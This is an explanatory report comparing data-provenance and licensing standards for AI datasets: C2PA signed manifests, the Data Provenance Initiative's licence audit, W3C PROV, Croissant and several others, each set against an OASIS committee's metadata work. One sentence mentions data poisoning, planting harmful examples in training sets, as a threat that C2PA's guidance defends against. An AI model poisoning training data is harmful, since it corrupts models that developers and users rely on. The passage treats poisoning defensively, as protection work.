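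2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns the file into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel would produce a different string. The camera adds the string as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
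4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into one record, the manifest, and embeds this in the image file.
5. The recipient's software checks the signature, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signer's certificate against a list of trusted issuers.

The hash has to leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest, because the manifest contains the hash. In an example from *Writing assertions and actions*, a Content Authenticity Initiative guide for software developers, the excluded part is 51,179 bytes long.

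If every check succeeds, the recipient knows that the photograph and its record have not changed since they were signed, and that the signer had a trusted certificate. The credentials do not show whether the assertions are true, as C2PA says in its explainer. A camera would sign a photograph of a staged accident just as it would sign one of a real accident.

The signature also doesn't normally identify the photographer. Since January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates issued to hardware and software, and a person or company that wants to be named needs an extension to the standard. Anyone can strip the manifest from a file, but C2PA allows an invisible watermark or a "fingerprint" of the image, which software can use to find a stored copy of the manifest online.

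C2PA also handles files made from other files. If an editor combines three clips into one video, the new manifest can include each clip's manifest, so the video's history branches back to each clip. The viewer usually doesn't have the original clips and can't recalculate their hashes, so the editing software checks each clip when the editor adds it and records the result.

### Whether C2PA covers only images

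On its public page, OASIS distinguishes the committee's standards from C2PA's by incorrectly saying that C2PA "focuses on image provenance". C2PA's explainer covers video, audio and documents as well as images. By November 2023, more than a year before the committee existed, the specification already supported sound and video formats, PDF and Office documents, and fonts, as well as hashing a collection of files together.

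C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the signed records to training datasets and models so that AI developers can detect tampering. The dangers it covers include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set.

C2PA protects a record against later changes, while the committee specifies what a dataset's record should contain. A supplier could probably use both, because C2PA lets others define their own assertions. In the invented example from the first section, the broker Larkfield Data could put its record for the Penrow Foods survey into a C2PA manifest and sign it along with a hash of the survey file. The buyer would then notice if anyone deleted answers or changed the licence afterwards. But the signature would still be valid if Larkfield had misdescribed the respondents' consent from the start.

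There is no documented cooperation between the OASIS committee and C2PA. OASIS's page only compares the two, and the committee's charter doesn't list C2PA as related work.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

Critics of the committee's approach commonly object that suppliers write their own records and may get them wrong, by mistake or on purpose. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group linked to the MIT Media Lab, has measured a similar problem in public datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections of text for fine-tuning language models.

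For each dataset, they gathered the licences stated on GitHub, on Hugging Face, on Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to their code and data) and in the original paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying software. If they found several, they applied the strictest terms. They then compared the result with the label on each of the three sites.

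The sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the audit, about 30% had none. On Hugging Face, the datasets' creators had stated a licence for more than two thirds of the datasets that appeared to lack one.

Mahari and colleagues also report that the labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures include many datasets that had no label on the site but turned out to have a restrictive licence. A label that allows commercial use when the dataset's authors did not is more dangerous than a missing label, because a buyer who sees no label at least knows to investigate. The table below shows how common this error was, calculated from the audit's counts.

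| Site | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Authors allowed it | Auditors found no licence | Authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 (22%) | 58 (11%) |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 (35%) | 122 (26%) |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 (9%) | 7 (2%) |

A company that trusted the commercial labels on Hugging Face would therefore have broken the authors' terms with about one dataset in four. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the auditors counted text generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial. OpenAI's terms forbid using that text to build competing models, but the auditors note that these terms may not bind people who got the text from somebody else.

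The audit supports only part of the objection. Many of the wrong labels seem to come from contributors to the sites who mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The auditors accepted the dataset authors' own statements, so they did not measure how often suppliers misdescribe their own data. The datasets were also public, and universities helped to create 69% of them. A commercial broker has a reason to be careful because it can be sued for a false entry, but it also loses a sale if it admits to a problem, so the error rate for paid data could be higher or lower.

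The figures date from 2023, and the sites' labels may have improved since. In 2024 the group published *Consent in Crisis*, a study of websites' growing restrictions on AI crawlers, and also audited speech and video datasets.

The charter says that the Alliance coordinated with the MIT project and found "synergies but no duplication of effort". That is a fair description of the work, because the researchers reconstruct the history of public datasets after release, while the committee wants suppliers to record it beforehand. But both record much of the same information, including sources, creators, licences and dates. The researchers also designed a "Data Provenance Card", a summary that software generates from their records. A developer who merges several collections can join their cards together.

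### The committee's answer to false records

The committee has not published a direct reply to the objection. The closest is a remark on OASIS's page by Omar Santos of Cisco, who praises the committee for creating "standardized descriptors at the point of data creation". Such descriptors would help with the errors in the audit. If a dataset's creators record the licence and that record stays with the data, nobody has to guess the licence later from the code.

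The automatic checks the charter mentions could catch some other errors. In its invitation to comment on the draft, OASIS describes a "critical need for automation-based validation" of data's origin, quality and intended use. Software can reject a record that has no licence or that gives a collection date in the future. It could also search a supposedly pseudonymised file for e-mail addresses. But it can't tell from the file whether Penrow gave Larkfield permission to sell the survey. The buyer would need confirmation from Penrow or an auditor. Stefan Hagen's proposed pointer to verifiable claims could provide that confirmation if the committee adopted his proposal.

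### W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes *PROV-DM*, a general model for describing how something came about. Its three basic building blocks are entities, things such as files; activities, which use or produce entities; and agents, the people, organisations or software responsible. In the invented example, the survey file is an entity, running the questionnaire is the activity that produced it, and Penrow is the agent. If Larkfield merged the survey with two others, the merged file would be a new entity with a "derived from" link to each of the three.

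The charter describes PROV as "focused on web provenance", but W3C calls the model "domain-agnostic". W3C's examples include somebody driving a car from Boston to Cambridge and a baker adding eggs to a mixture.

According to the charter, the Alliance compared its metadata with parts of PROV and found "minimal overlap". The charter doesn't include the comparison, so readers can't check it field by field. The claim is plausible for the fields on use, because PROV's core has no dedicated term for a licence or a permitted storage location. It is less plausible for the rest of version 1.0.0, because a dataset's issuer and origin correspond to PROV's agents and its generation method to an activity.

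PROV also lets a user describe the provenance of a provenance record, such as who wrote it and when. A buyer could then see that Larkfield, not Penrow, had filled in the consent field, though PROV would not establish whether the entry was correct.

### Croissant and OpenLineage

Croissant is a metadata format for machine-learning datasets, developed by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, builds on PROV instead of defining its own terms for provenance. It can trace the origin of a whole dataset, a file or an individual record. The committee's charter covers provenance only down to the level of columns, so Croissant would be more useful to a buyer who has to find one respondent's answers.

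Publishers can also use Croissant to state permitted uses in standard codes, such as "Non-Commercial Use". A program can then check a planned use against the code before it downloads the data. As with the committee's metadata, this check works only if the publisher chose the right code.

MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, which large hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle include. The count covers all datasets that use the format, whether or not their publishers have filled in the new provenance fields. There is no comparable figure for the Alliance's standards. Croissant is still the most serious alternative to the committee's format for public datasets, though the committee's charter doesn't mention it.

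The charter mentions OpenLineage, an open framework for recording how data moves through a company's systems, and calls it complementary. For example, Larkfield could use OpenLineage to document the step in which it merged several surveys, then summarise that step in the record it sends to the buyer. The charter does not describe any joint work.

### The AI Alliance and Hugging Face

The charter says that the Data & Trust Alliance's metadata has been "integrated into Hugging Face model cards" on the recommendation of the AI Alliance. A model card is a page that describes a trained model, including its uses and limits. It would be an odd place for the history of a single dataset, since developers often train a model on hundreds of datasets.

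The AI Alliance's template is a dataset card adapted from Hugging Face's own. The charter probably uses the wrong term, although a separate project for model cards may exist. Contributors use the template to describe where the data came from, who produced it, how they processed it and whether it contains personal information. They answer mostly in free text, which software can't compare as easily as fixed fields. The template has no separate fields for storage locations or consents, and it does not mention the Data & Trust Alliance's standards. Because it is the AI Alliance's own form, it does not show that Hugging Face has changed anything on its site.

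The AI Alliance has more ambitious plans for checking records than the committee does. In its draft criteria for open datasets, it says it will build software to ensure that datasets match the licence and provenance claimed for them. It has begun its catalogue with the Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, even though the charter describes it as an adopter of the Data & Trust Alliance's standards.

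### Two projects from autumn 2026

Apache Sourcelume is an open-source project that offers a format for recording a dataset's origin, licence and "custody chain" (the list of those who have held the data), and a public registry for storing these records. In *Tiny model, full provenance*, Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) report trying the format on DFM Mímir, a public training corpus.

Sourcelume has a second kind of record, for trained models. A developer lists the datasets used in training, with the amount of text from each, and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. The idea comes from the bill of materials, a list of components that software companies supply with their products. The committee may include something similar in its planned specification on data lineage for AI compliance.

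Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume does not decide whether a licensing claim is true. To deal with false records, they would give every record a permanent public address so that outsiders can compare it with other evidence. This would help less with data that companies sell privately, because outsiders can't inspect the files.

NISO, a US standards organisation for libraries and publishing, announced a 12-month pilot in October to develop a minimum set of metadata for tracking sources when AI systems retrieve scholarly content (NISO, 2026). People increasingly read an AI system's summary of a journal article without visiting the publisher's site, and the system may not name the article. NISO's metadata would help a publisher get credit each time a system uses an article, whereas the committee's record helps a company decide whether to acquire a dataset. NISO's announcement doesn't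 mention OASIS.

### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

Laws in California and the EU require some of the same information from model developers rather than dataset suppliers. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish the sources or owners of their datasets, the collection period, and whether the data include personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent. A developer could take much of this from version 1.0.0 records, but would need other sources for the number of data points and the date it first used each dataset. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, for which developers will rarely have a supplier's record. The committee's charter lists a study of how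 the standards fit such rules only as possible additional work.

### Which links are documented

The Alliance mapped its standards to a framework for managing data in the cloud from the EDM Council, a trade association for data management. The charter's most specific commitment is "full alignment" of the metadata in the framework's next update.

OASIS published the charter before the committee first met, so the contacts it describes were the Alliance's and are not agreements with the committee. The charter gives only the Alliance's account of them. The table compares the main projects on this point and three others.

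| Project | What it describes | Who makes the record | What a recipient can check | Link to the committee's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Media files; also datasets and models | Cameras and other devices or software | Whether the file or record has changed since signing | None documented |
| Data Provenance Initiative | Public AI training datasets | Outside researchers | The licence, by following a link to it | Charter reports coordination with the Alliance |
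| W3C PROV | Anything with a history | Anyone, including software | Whether the record is consistent, but not whether it is true | Charter reports a mapping by the Alliance |
| Croissant | Machine-learning datasets | Dataset publishers and hosting sites | Whether a planned use fits the stated permissions | None documented |
| OpenLineage | Data moving through a company's systems | Data-processing software | Unclear from the charter | Charter calls it complementary |
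| AI Alliance dataset card | Open datasets | Contributors | Claims about licence and provenance, once the planned software exists | Charter reports adoption of the Alliance's standards |
| Apache Sourcelume | Datasets and the training data of models | Dataset and model producers | Whether a public record agrees with other evidence | None documented |
| NISO pilot | Scholarly content that AI systems retrieve | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | None documented |
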